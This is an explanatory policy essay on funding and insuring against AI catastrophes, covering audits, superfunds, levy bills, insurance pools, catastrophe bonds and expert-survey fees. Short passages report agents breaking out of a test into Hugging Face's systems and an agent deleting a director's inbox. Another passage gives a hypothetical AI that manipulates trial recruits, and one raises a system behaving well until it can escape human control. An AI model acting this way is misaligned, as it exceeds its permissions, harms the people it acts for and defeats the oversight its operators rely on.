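Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor can check claims that an office like New York's would otherwise have to take largely on trust. The usefulness of the audit depends on who chooses the auditor and who pays.

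In an ordinary corporate audit, the company chooses and pays its auditor. An AI auditor hired this way would be in a weaker position than a state bank supervisor, because a developer can change auditors more easily than a bank can change its charter. Suppose an audit firm has five clients that each pay $2 million a year. A harsh report that drives one away costs the firm a fifth of its income, and the other four may decide they prefer a more lenient auditor.

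If the state chose the auditor and billed the developer, the developer couldn't punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. The auditor would then depend on the state for future work, which is a problem if the state wants to attract AI companies. The state could reduce both kinds of pressure by appointing auditors for fixed terms and dismissing them only for bad work.

Neither approach would create more people able to audit a frontier model. Many of those who can will have worked for a developer or will hope to, and the developer controls most of the evidence they need. An audit law therefore has to give auditors access to models and internal records as well as protect their income. A state could also copy the rotation that bank examiners use, alternating between auditors picked by the developer and auditors picked by the state. If the developer's auditors consistently found fewer problems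 at the same company, the state would have good evidence that who picks the auditor affects the result.

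## Proposals for AI levies and funds

New York's fee will pay for supervising AI developers but not for accidents. Other proposals would raise far more money. Legal scholars have mostly looked for ways to pay for disasters, while members of Congress have mostly wanted to help workers or give the public a share of AI profits.

### An AI Superfund

Frazier's *Building an AI Superfund* (2024) proposes that states bill companies for the public cost of recovering from harm that AI causes. The bills would go to both the labs that build advanced models and large corporations that adopt AI quickly. The money might be used to restore public services after a wave of cyberattacks, or to help people whose jobs AI has replaced. Unlike the federal Superfund, the scheme includes no advance tax, so a state would receive no money from it until after the harm.

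Frazier's model is Vermont's Climate Superfund Act of 2024, which charges fossil fuel companies responsible for more than about a billion tons of greenhouse gases. NRDC, an environmental group whose lawyers are helping to defend the act, describes it as a one-time assessment in *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law*. Each company owes a share of Vermont's costs of adapting to climate change, based on the fuel it produced and refined from 1995 to 2024.

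That method is hard to copy for AI. Vermont can divide the bill by tons of carbon dioxide because each ton warms the climate by the same amount whichever company's oil it came from, but harm from AI has no such unit. Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it looks, because a few companies make most of the advanced and popular models. But suppose a state spends $100 million recovering from cyberattacks and traces 30% of the damage to AI. If it splits the $30 million by number of users, a developer with half the users owes $15 million, even if its models refuse nearly every request to help hackers. Frazier also concedes it is "a big assumption" that attacks can be traced to AI at all.

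The climate laws are also in legal trouble. On August 31, 2026, a federal court struck down New York's version, which counted companies' emissions worldwide (Sidley, *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act*, 2026). The court treated the law as strict liability for global emissions, which the federal Clean Air Act does not let states impose (Holland & Knight, 2026). It added that New York could not bill foreign producers, because foreign affairs are a federal matter. A second federal judge ruled against the law in September, according to Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*.

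Vermont's own law was still in force at that point. A federal court in Vermont heard two challenges to it in March 2026 but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. The law's prospects look poor because the New York ruling relied on a 2021 appeals court decision that also binds the Vermont court, as Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court could settle the matter for every state in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, which it was due to hear in October. A decision may not come until spring 2027, according to Winters's *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* (2026).

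An AI Superfund would not necessarily fail for the same reasons. The New York ruling depends mainly on the Clean Air Act, and no comparable federal law governs AI, though Congress could pass one that overrides state charges. Billing a Chinese developer might still intrude on foreign affairs. Frazier also mentions the objection that Vermont is punishing companies for conduct that was legal at the time. A state could weaken that objection by passing its AI law before the harm occurs and charging developers only for what they do after it takes effect. This would also give developers some warning of the charge, which could not influence their behavior otherwise.

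### Shared residual liability

Frazier's scheme doesn't say who pays if the responsible developer is bankrupt. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurance companies cover claims against one that has failed.

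Suppose six developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing $100 billion of damage, and each could pay $40 billion before going bankrupt. The other five would split the remaining $60 billion, or $12 billion each. If one developer halves its risk, the expected savings are:

| Who saves | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that halves its risk | $20 million a year | $20 million a year |
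| The five other developers together | $0 | $30 million a year |
| Victims and taxpayers | $30 million a year | $0 |

The careful developer saves no more than before, but each of its rivals now saves $6 million a year. That gives the rivals a reason to press for precautions or help pay for them. The incentive is much stronger than in the nuclear pool because six companies share the bill, rather than the owners of 95 reactors. Even at the 1 in 100,000 odds assumed earlier for a reactor, each rival would save $60,000 a year, compared with about $800 for a reactor owner.

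It is less clear whether rivals could act on this incentive. To judge one another's precautions, they would need to see models and security arrangements that they now keep secret, and a developer might demand more caution just to slow a competitor down. Friedman suggests that developers could share safety tools, agree on outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that offers more coverage to members with better precautions. Large American law firms, which also compete, already insure one another through mutuals. Congress could add an antitrust exemption to make safety agreements legal.

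The scheme would divide the bill among firms according to their riskiness, which Friedman would approximate with a formula that includes each firm's computing power, AI revenue, and number of model parameters (the values a model learns in training). Friedman compares this to the FDIC's formulas, but the FDIC's measures help predict which banks will fail, whereas computing power, parameters and revenue mostly measure how large a developer is, so a developer that greatly improved its security would owe the same share as before.

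A better formula would help somewhat. In the example, there is about a 0.5% chance each year that one of a developer's five rivals causes a disaster. If good precautions cut the developer's share of the $60 billion from 20% to 18%, the developer would save about $6 million a year, on top of the $20 million it saves by making its own disaster less likely.

Sharing the loss could also make the developer at fault less careful. Friedman's main answer is to make that developer pay everything it can before the others owe anything. But this might bankrupt a company close to an important safety advance, or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. The law could instead have the others pay sooner and treat their money as a loan to the developer. Friedman adds that a developer can already leave losses to the public by going bankrupt, so the scheme mostly moves the existing moral hazard onto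 companies better able to reduce it. This is persuasive if the others pay only after the developer goes bankrupt, but less so if they pay earlier, because the developer then gets help it would not have had before.

The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely hold developers responsible, there will be few unpaid judgments to share.

### Government-backed insurance

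*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a system like the one under the Price-Anderson Act, because commercial insurers struggle to price harm from AI. Its examples include self-driving cars and medical software that estimates patients' risks, where the harm would usually be many separate injuries. For these uses, a government program could collect premiums while insurers gathered enough claims data to set their own prices.

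If insurers can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, the government probably can't either. But the government can tax and borrow, so it can pay a loss that would bankrupt an insurer. A government guarantee is therefore better at ensuring that victims are compensated than at setting the right premium. If the premium is too low, the guarantee subsidizes AI developers, as the nuclear liability cap probably subsidizes reactors.

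### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed three large charges on AI companies in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June, Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August, and Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September.

| Sponsor | Who pays | What they pay | What the money buys |
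|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Large AI companies | A yearly tax of at least 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more | Grants to create jobs |
| Kelly | The largest technology companies | Taxes on AI and digital advertising | Worker programs and higher unemployment benefits |
| Sanders | Companies with more than $200 million of yearly AI receipts | A one-time tax equal to half the company, paid in stock | Payments to the public, health care, education and housing |

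All three proposals would direct the money mainly to workers or the public, not to victims of AI accidents. The taxes proposed by Rep. Greg Casar and Senator Mark Kelly are still hazard levies if job losses count as the hazard. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Casar, 2026) presents the tax as a way to offset layoffs. Kelly's supporters make a similar case in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Kelly, 2026), and *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) outlines the taxes in Kelly's plan.

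Casar's bill has the most detailed formula. A company would owe the larger of two amounts, one based on its AI revenue and the other on the value of its tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue calculation. If it processed tokens worth $20 billion because it gave much of its service away, it would instead owe $400 million under the token calculation. The token calculation therefore determines the levy only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue.

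Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise when it is higher. The fund would therefore grow when more people need work, whereas the coal fee brings in less as the industry declines. But the rate depends on overall unemployment, so a developer whose products replaced no workers would pay the same rate as one whose products replaced thousands, and both would pay more in a recession unrelated to AI. A company with $10 billion of revenue would owe $300 million even at full employment, which casts doubt on one supporter's claim that the tax would raise little if AI does not replace many jobs.

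The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company that uses such a model pays the tax, and only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. This rule makes sense for a tax on job losses, but in an accident fund it would let a developer release a dangerous model for free and owe nothing when others used it.

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is more a claim to part of the industry's wealth than a levy on harm. It would cover chips, data centers and advanced robots as well as AI models. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to a federal trust fund. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs.

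Sanders estimated that the first payments would be about $1,000 a person. For roughly 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion a year, which would require a fund worth $6.8 trillion and companies worth twice that. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its stock, so the money would have to come from dividends. The companies would need to pay out about 5% of their value each year, several times what large American technology companies usually pay. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

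AI stock would also be a poor reserve for accidents. An AI disaster would probably cut the value of the fund just when victims needed money. American decommissioning trusts can't buy nuclear stocks for the same reason. But Sanders's bill would also have a seven-member commission vote the government's shares and choose directors for the companies, with public safety among its goals. Holding half the votes in a company could change its behavior much more than a 3% tax. But the commission must also protect the fund's finances, so it would have a reason to be lenient with companies whose dividends the public had come to rely on.

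### The dispute over a liability shield

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not protect AI companies from liability. *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026) reports that his remarks followed public warnings from AI researchers, including one at Anthropic who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. Bessent accused the labs of admitting such a risk while asking the government to take on the liability, which he said would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people."

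The remarks are a problem for anyone who wants to copy the Price-Anderson Act's capped pool. The nuclear industry wanted the cap, and pooling later became part of what it had to accept in return. If the government won't offer AI developers a cap, they have much less reason to agree to a pool, and Congress would have to impose the pool on them.

Refusing a shield doesn't make the companies able to pay, though. If a developer causes $100 billion of damage but has only $40 billion, $60 billion goes unpaid with or without a shield. Bessent's position preserves the developer's incentive to protect its own $40 billion, but it provides nothing for the victims whose losses the developer can't cover.

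Friedman's scheme might fit that position better, because the developer at fault would get no cap. The other developers might still need one, because a large enough disaster could otherwise bankrupt companies that had done nothing wrong, and investors would have to consider that risk before funding any of them. Bessent's remarks did not address the difference between limiting what a company owes for someone else's accident and excusing it from paying for its own. They are also one official's account of the administration's position, which Congress or a later administration could change.

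### What a developer could do to lower the bill

The Casar bill charges for revenue or tokens, and Friedman's formula includes computing power. A fund could also charge according to an expert assessment of risk or a record of past incidents. Each basis would reward different behavior:

| Basis of the charge | Ways to lower the bill that reduce danger | Ways that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sell less of a risky product | Give it away, bundle it with other products, or move income to an affiliate |
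| Computing power used in training | Train less capable models | Find a method that gets the same abilities from less computing |
| Tokens | Limit how much people use the model | Shorten its output, or fit more text into each token |
| Assessed risk | Take precautions that the assessor can verify | Do well on the assessment without becoming safer |
| Incident record | Prevent incidents | Hide them or define them narrowly |

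Revenue is the easiest to measure because companies already report it for other taxes. It also partly reflects a company's ability to pay. But a developer can train a dangerous model and use it only inside the company, where it earns no direct revenue. Casar's bill is meant to close part of this gap by counting some transactions between related companies.

A charge on computing power could apply as soon as training begins. At $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, a developer would pay $100 million for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If it found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing, it would pay only $50 million. Sanders's bill sets its threshold for covered models at 10²⁵ operations and would have the Treasury adjust it every year as training becomes more efficient. These adjustments would keep the law up to date, but they would not reward a developer for better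 security.

Tokens measure how much people use a model, including free use, but not what they use it for. A million tokens of recipes count as much as a million tokens of instructions for an attack if they sell for the same price. Casar's bill taxes the value of tokens instead of their number, so a developer couldn't save much by fitting more text into each one. The developer could still lower its tax by undervaluing free tokens.

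A charge based on assessed risk could reward actual precautions, as private insurance did for fuel tanks in Michigan. The charge could depend on an assessor's judgment, as Trout's proposed fee for training runs would, but a developer would then also gain from appearing safer than it is. An assessor can more easily verify whether a developer has restricted access to its model files than whether the model will behave well in every situation.

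An incident record relies less on judgment, but it may discourage developers from reporting problems. Pringle mentions a case in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such a disclosure raised a developer's bill by $50 million, the developer would have a strong reason to hide the next incident. To deter this, the penalty for concealment, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, would have to exceed the saving. With a 10% chance, the penalty would need to be more than $500 million. The record would also be of little use in estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened.

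A fund could combine two of these bases. For example, it could charge 1% of revenue and multiply the result by a risk rating between 0.8 and 1.5, the range that Europe's bank fund used. A developer with $10 billion of revenue would pay $80 million at the lowest rating and $150 million at the highest. It could therefore save up to $70 million by lowering its rating, which would give it an incentive to be careful.

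### A pool of six developers

The nuclear pool can provide about $15 billion for one accident, not counting a small surcharge. Six AI developers could match that amount by paying $2.5 billion each. If one of them went bankrupt and paid nothing, the other five would owe $3 billion each.

| Total loss | Each of six | Each of five, if one pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion (the nuclear pool) | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |
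| $67 billion (Deepwater Horizon) | $11.2 billion | $13.4 billion |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $20.8 billion | $25 billion |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the United States) | $2.7 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

The last two losses are estimates that Friedman cites to show how large a catastrophe can be. Whether a developer could pay its share depends on its size:

| Developer's yearly revenue | To pay $2.5 billion | To pay $11.2 billion |
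|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 5 years of revenue | 22 years |
| $10 billion | 3 months | 13 months |
| $50 billion | 18 days | 12 weeks |

The $500 million row represents a developer at the revenue threshold in New York's law, so an equal split could easily ruin the smallest developers it covers. Letting developers pay over time, as reactor owners can, would help the larger ones more. On the nuclear schedule, a developer with a $2.5 billion share would pay about $390 million a year, which is manageable on revenue of $10 billion but not on $500 million.

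Revenue also overstates what these companies can afford, because many of them lose money. A developer without profits would have to borrow or sell stock to pay its share just after an AI disaster, when investors might be trying to leave the industry.

Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue would protect small developers but make the pool depend on the largest. Suppose one developer has half the industry's revenue and five others have a tenth each. After a $15 billion loss, the largest would owe $7.5 billion and the others $1.5 billion each. If the largest caused the accident and went bankrupt, the others would owe $3 billion each, twice as much.

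Collecting in advance would avoid some of these problems but take a long time. If six developers each had $10 billion of revenue and paid 3% of it into a reserve, they would raise $1.8 billion a year. Without interest or growth, they would need more than eight years to save $15 billion and more than 37 years to save $67 billion. Even if they put all their revenue into the reserve, they would need more than 260 years to cover a loss of $16 trillion.

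## Where the precedents fail for catastrophic AI risk

The size of a possible AI disaster is one obstacle to copying an oil spill fund or a nuclear pool. Another is that the older levies relied on conditions that made them easier to set, collect or spend, and frontier AI meets few of those conditions.

| What older levies relied on | Where it held | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A record of past losses | Fuel tanks, bank failures | A few years of incidents, none of them catastrophic |
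| Damage that money can repair | Oil spills, abandoned mines | True of a large cyberattack, but not of the worst cases |
| A traceable source | Reactors, mines | Often open to dispute |
| Many solvent payers | 95 reactors, over 4,000 banks | A handful of developers, many of them unprofitable |
| Slow technical change | Coal mining, reactors | Large changes within months |
| A physical quantity to tax | Barrels, tons, kilowatt-hours | Computing power, which measures danger poorly |
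| One jurisdiction | Mines and reactors stay where they are | Developers, users and victims in different countries |

No older levy had all seven advantages. There is no record of large American accidents to guide the nuclear pool, and Congress created Superfund partly because some polluters had disappeared. An AI fund would have to operate without most of these advantages at once.

When an AI agent causes harm, the business using it may blame the developer. The developer may reply that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access, as Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* explains. It can also be hard to find out what happened, because such agents leave a thin audit trail and may not behave the same way twice. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a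 director at Meta's AI lab.

A law could settle many of these disputes in advance by making the developer liable, just as nuclear law makes the reactor's operator liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) would extend this liability to misuse, and points out that a nuclear operator is liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate.

National borders are harder to deal with. The United States could tax foreign crude oil when an importer brought it into the country, but a foreign AI model can reach American users without passing through a port. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, local courts probably have jurisdiction over the company, but the American developer's responsibility is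 unsettled. An American fund would have to decide whether to pay the chatbot's victims. If it did, American developers would be paying for harm in other countries while their foreign competitors contributed nothing to the fund.

The tax base is a smaller problem. Trout's 2024 proposal for a government indemnity would charge for "effective compute", the number of computing operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently the developer uses them. If a new method halves the operations needed for the same abilities, the multiplier doubles and the charge stays the same. But an agency would have to keep updating the multiplier, and the Department of Energy left the nuclear waste fee unchanged for 30 years.

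### Harms that no fund could repair

Some very expensive AI disasters would still be recoverable. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion. If six developers split that cost equally, each would owe about $1.7 billion. Money helps companies rebuild their systems after such an attack.

Money is much less useful after a disaster that destroys the courts and banks through which a fund would pay, and useless after human extinction. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, observes that nobody would be left to sue. Governments usually back private insurers, but Trout notes that governments too would be unable to pay the damages from an existential catastrophe.

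In theory, the government could still charge for such a risk in advance. American agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. A developer with a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing extinction would then owe $80 billion a year, which would put it out of business. With a one-in-a-billion chance, it would owe $80 million a year and could easily carry on. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a new AI model, so regulators setting a corrective tax would in effect be deciding whether to allow the model at all.

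### Do the 2026 incidents form a loss record?

For recoverable harms, a good record of past losses would make pricing much easier. Insurers have used the same nine criteria for decades to judge whether they can insure a new risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that generative AI fails three of them outright. Insurers don't know how often losses will occur or how large they could get, and they can't see how their customers use AI.

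OpenAI has started to publish information that could help. In September 2026 it disclosed six incidents of agents misbehaving, its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The best-known case, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public (Gibson 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). A month later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of these "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

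OpenAI's reports are useful evidence of how agents fail and how long a failure can go unnoticed, but they are not yet a loss record. An insurer also needs to know what each incident cost, how many agents were running without incident, and whether other developers count incidents the same way. OpenAI's reports come from one company applying its own framework, whereas the study of Michigan's fuel tanks drew on records of about 236,000 tanks.

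Even a complete record of small incidents would be little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe. If each of six developers had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all six would go ten years without one. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore couldn't rule out a risk far higher than anyone should accept.

CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modeled partly on the system aviation workers use to report safety problems. Trout says AI has one advantage over nuclear power, since testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. The database and this kind of testing should help insurers price common failures.

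The government could ask insurers to estimate their losses from disasters that have never happened, as it already does for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that each year the Treasury describes an attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

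Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, though they acknowledge that one AI disaster might set off others and spread much further than these scenarios do. The exercise would also not be enough to set a fee, because it estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is.

### Asking experts to set the fee

Trout's indemnity program would get the probability from a survey. Developers above a threshold of effective compute would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the chance that a model of a given size causes each one. If the experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. The survey might run every year, with fees fixed between surveys.

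Experts could answer carelessly or dishonestly, so Trout would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted. Its score is

ln(x/y),

where x is the share of experts who gave the answer and y is the (geometric) average share they predicted.

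Suppose the survey question is whether a training run has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. For simplicity, assume every expert predicts that 25% of respondents will say yes.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 40% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
| No | 75% | 60% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 |

At $10,000 a point, each expert who said yes earns $4,700 and each who said no loses $2,200, even though most experts said no. Experts receive a separate score for accurate predictions.

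This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the average respondent predicts, so answering honestly looks like the best strategy. This holds only if the expert also expects a large majority of the others to be honest.

The method cannot detect a mistake that most experts share, because it never compares their answers with what happens. Suppose the true chance of the $100 billion disaster is 1 in 100, but nearly all the experts sincerely believe it is 1 in 1,000. The fee is then $100 million when it should be $1 billion. If the experts predict that 5% of them will say 1 in 100 and only 2% do, the experts who gave the correct answer score ln(0.02/0.05), or −0.92, and lose $9,200 each.

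Published surveys could also interfere with the method, which needs predictions that come from each person's own knowledge. Trout would bar participants from polling other experts just before the official survey for this reason, but researchers already publish large surveys of what AI experts think about these risks.

Developers have a reason to lie, since a false answer that lowered a $100 million fee by 1% would save $1 million, far more than the few thousand dollars at stake in the example. Trout suggests much larger rewards for honesty, or leaving a developer's answer out when calculating its own fee. Developers might then agree to understate one another's risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

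These remedies cause problems of their own. Developers are surveyed mainly because they know things about their models that nobody else does, so if the program ignores a developer's answer about its own model, it loses the best-informed one. The independent experts may also have a stake in the fee, because Trout wants the fees to support safety research and any safety researchers on the panel could benefit from a high one.

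The design also has to reward precautions, which a fee based only on effective compute would not do. The survey would have to ask about each developer separately, and outsiders would need to know what precautions each one takes. A well-run survey would probably combine expert opinion better than one agency would, but it can't supply knowledge that the experts don't have.

### Punishing near misses

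Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that when a small harm reveals a larger danger, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk the company took. In his example in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company could afford to compensate them, but a more capable system with the same tendency to deceive might do far more damage.

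Suppose a catastrophe causing H dollars of harm happens once for every n near misses. If courts charge the developer H/n for each near miss, the developer pays for the whole expected harm before the catastrophe occurs. But H/n can't exceed what the developer and its insurers can pay. If they can pay $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the method can cover a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion.

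Weil acknowledges that this is a serious limitation. The risk that worries Weil most may give the least warning, because a system that understands its situation might behave well until it has a chance to escape human control. If near misses are rare, Weil thinks the government may need to approve models in advance, as it does with drugs.

Trout has other objections. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. It may be hard to tell which small harms signal a catastrophic risk. Juries would have to guess the size of that risk, so awards would vary widely, and a developer might reduce its damages more by spending on good lawyers than on safety work. Like a charge based on incident records, the threat of huge damages would give developers a reason to hide near misses.

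The proposal has one clear advantage over a survey. A court would look at what a particular system did, which is better evidence about its developer than an opinion about models of a certain size. The proposal is therefore probably best suited to risks that show up early and often.

### Catastrophe bonds

Punitive damages don't increase the amount available after a catastrophe. Insurers use catastrophe bonds to raise money for hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes them for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return, much like an insurance premium. The investors get their money back when the bond ends unless a defined disaster occurs first, in which case some or all of it goes toward the damage.

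The bond must define the disaster precisely. The article in AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | The event may not match the actual harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No need to prove which developer was responsible | A careful developer shares the cost of a careless one |

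A bond could use both a measurable event and a court ruling, setting the money aside when the event occurs and releasing it once the court confirms liability. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes letting each developer write its own trigger, and relies on investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is vague.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. That is at most about 3% of the $15 billion the nuclear pool can provide. Matching the pool would cost the developers $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion a year together. Unlike the nuclear pool's money, the bond money would be in place before a disaster, so it would still be available if the developers went bankrupt afterward.

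Few developers are likely to buy much of this protection voluntarily, since they would pay five to seven times the expected loss. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require it. They would also tie each developer's payments to an independent safety index, which would reward precautions if the index measured them well. Investors have a particular reason to be wary, because an AI disaster would probably also bring down AI shares. They could hedge by betting against technology stocks, but they would presumably demand a higher return to cover the cost.

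### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurers can inspect their customers and refuse to cover dangerous ones, which bondholders can't easily do. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout examines when this oversight prevents more harm than the insurance encourages. Insurers can help only if firms were already taking too little care. Trout thinks frontier developers probably are, because they are racing for market share, may be unable to pay for a disaster, and gain only part of the benefit from their own safety research.

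Whether insurers help depends on further conditions. They make more effort when they cover a few large companies and have a lot of money at stake in each. Specialized insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, such as the reactor owners' NEIL, do best. The law also has to make liability clear and strict. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. Trout describes cyber insurers that supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence.

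Insurers also need to know what kind of disaster they are covering, even if they can't estimate the risk well. Before September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited their terrorism coverage or stopped selling it.

A badly designed mandate would fail to meet most of these conditions. Trout expects that if the law required every AI business to carry $100 million of general liability insurance, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, and companies such as Google would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only frontier developers to buy insurance. The policies would have to cover specific catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more, and could not come from a developer's own subsidiary.

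Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the coverage limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and not to offer limits much above $500 million. The developers would therefore have to form a mutual, or the government would have to force insurers to create a joint pool. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but these conditions are demanding enough that the paper doesn't read as a sales pitch.

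Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI risk. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, and says that OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of coverage. One flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses at once, which makes it hard for insurers to spread the risk. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that coverage in the billions is still achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but predicts that catastrophic risks will need special arrangements such as a mutual, catastrophe bonds or government backing.

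### Paying for prevention or for permission

The best argument for an AI levy is that it could pay for prevention, which doesn't require anyone to price the risk correctly. Prevention is also the only useful way to spend the money on harms that no fund could repair. Suppose six developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $600 million a year, so a $60 million research program breaks even if it reduces the risk by a tenth.

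Developers are unlikely to pay for enough of this research themselves, because their competitors benefit from it too. Trout would use the indemnity fees to match developers' contributions to safety projects through quadratic financing, which favors projects that several developers support. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If six developers each give $1 million, the project gets $36 million, of which the government pays $30 million. The government adds nothing if a single developer gives the whole $6 million.

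The matching scheme would direct public money toward research that many developers find useful. But six developers could easily agree to support one another's favorite projects, and each $1 million they put in would bring $5 million of matching money. Trout acknowledges that the scheme needs protection against collusion. Developers might also choose research that improves their products more than it protects the public.

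The best argument against a levy is that it would let developers buy permission to endanger other people. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, a levy equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion. A developer that expects to earn $20 billion would pay it and go ahead without the consent of the people at risk. The NRC would not license a reactor that dangerous, whatever its owner offered to pay.

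An indemnity makes this worse, because the government promises to cover losses that might otherwise scare off investors. Trout also thinks that compensation funds financed by a flat tax, such as the oil spill fund, create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

A levy could also make strict regulation harder to pass. According to Weil, Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that it would rather see companies held responsible for actual catastrophes than have rules enforced before any harm occurred. A developer that already paid into a fund could make that argument more persuasively. Trout concedes that effective private oversight might keep the government from developing its own expertise, but argues that it can also help, as when car insurers lobbied for laws requiring airbags.

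The older levies don't seem to have stopped the government from regulating the industries that pay them. Congress required double hulls in the same law that authorized spending from the oil spill fund, coal operators need permits as well as bonds, and examiners inspect banks that pay insurance premiums. But regulators had a fairly good idea of what to require from a tanker or a mine. Weil argues that nobody can yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of a global ban on models above a certain level of capability. Governments could therefore be tempted to charge a fee instead of deciding how to regulate AI.

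A levy is less likely to become permission to take the risk if a regulator can still refuse a training run after the developer has offered to pay. Trout's indemnity program doesn't include that power, though Trout intends the program to supplement regulation.
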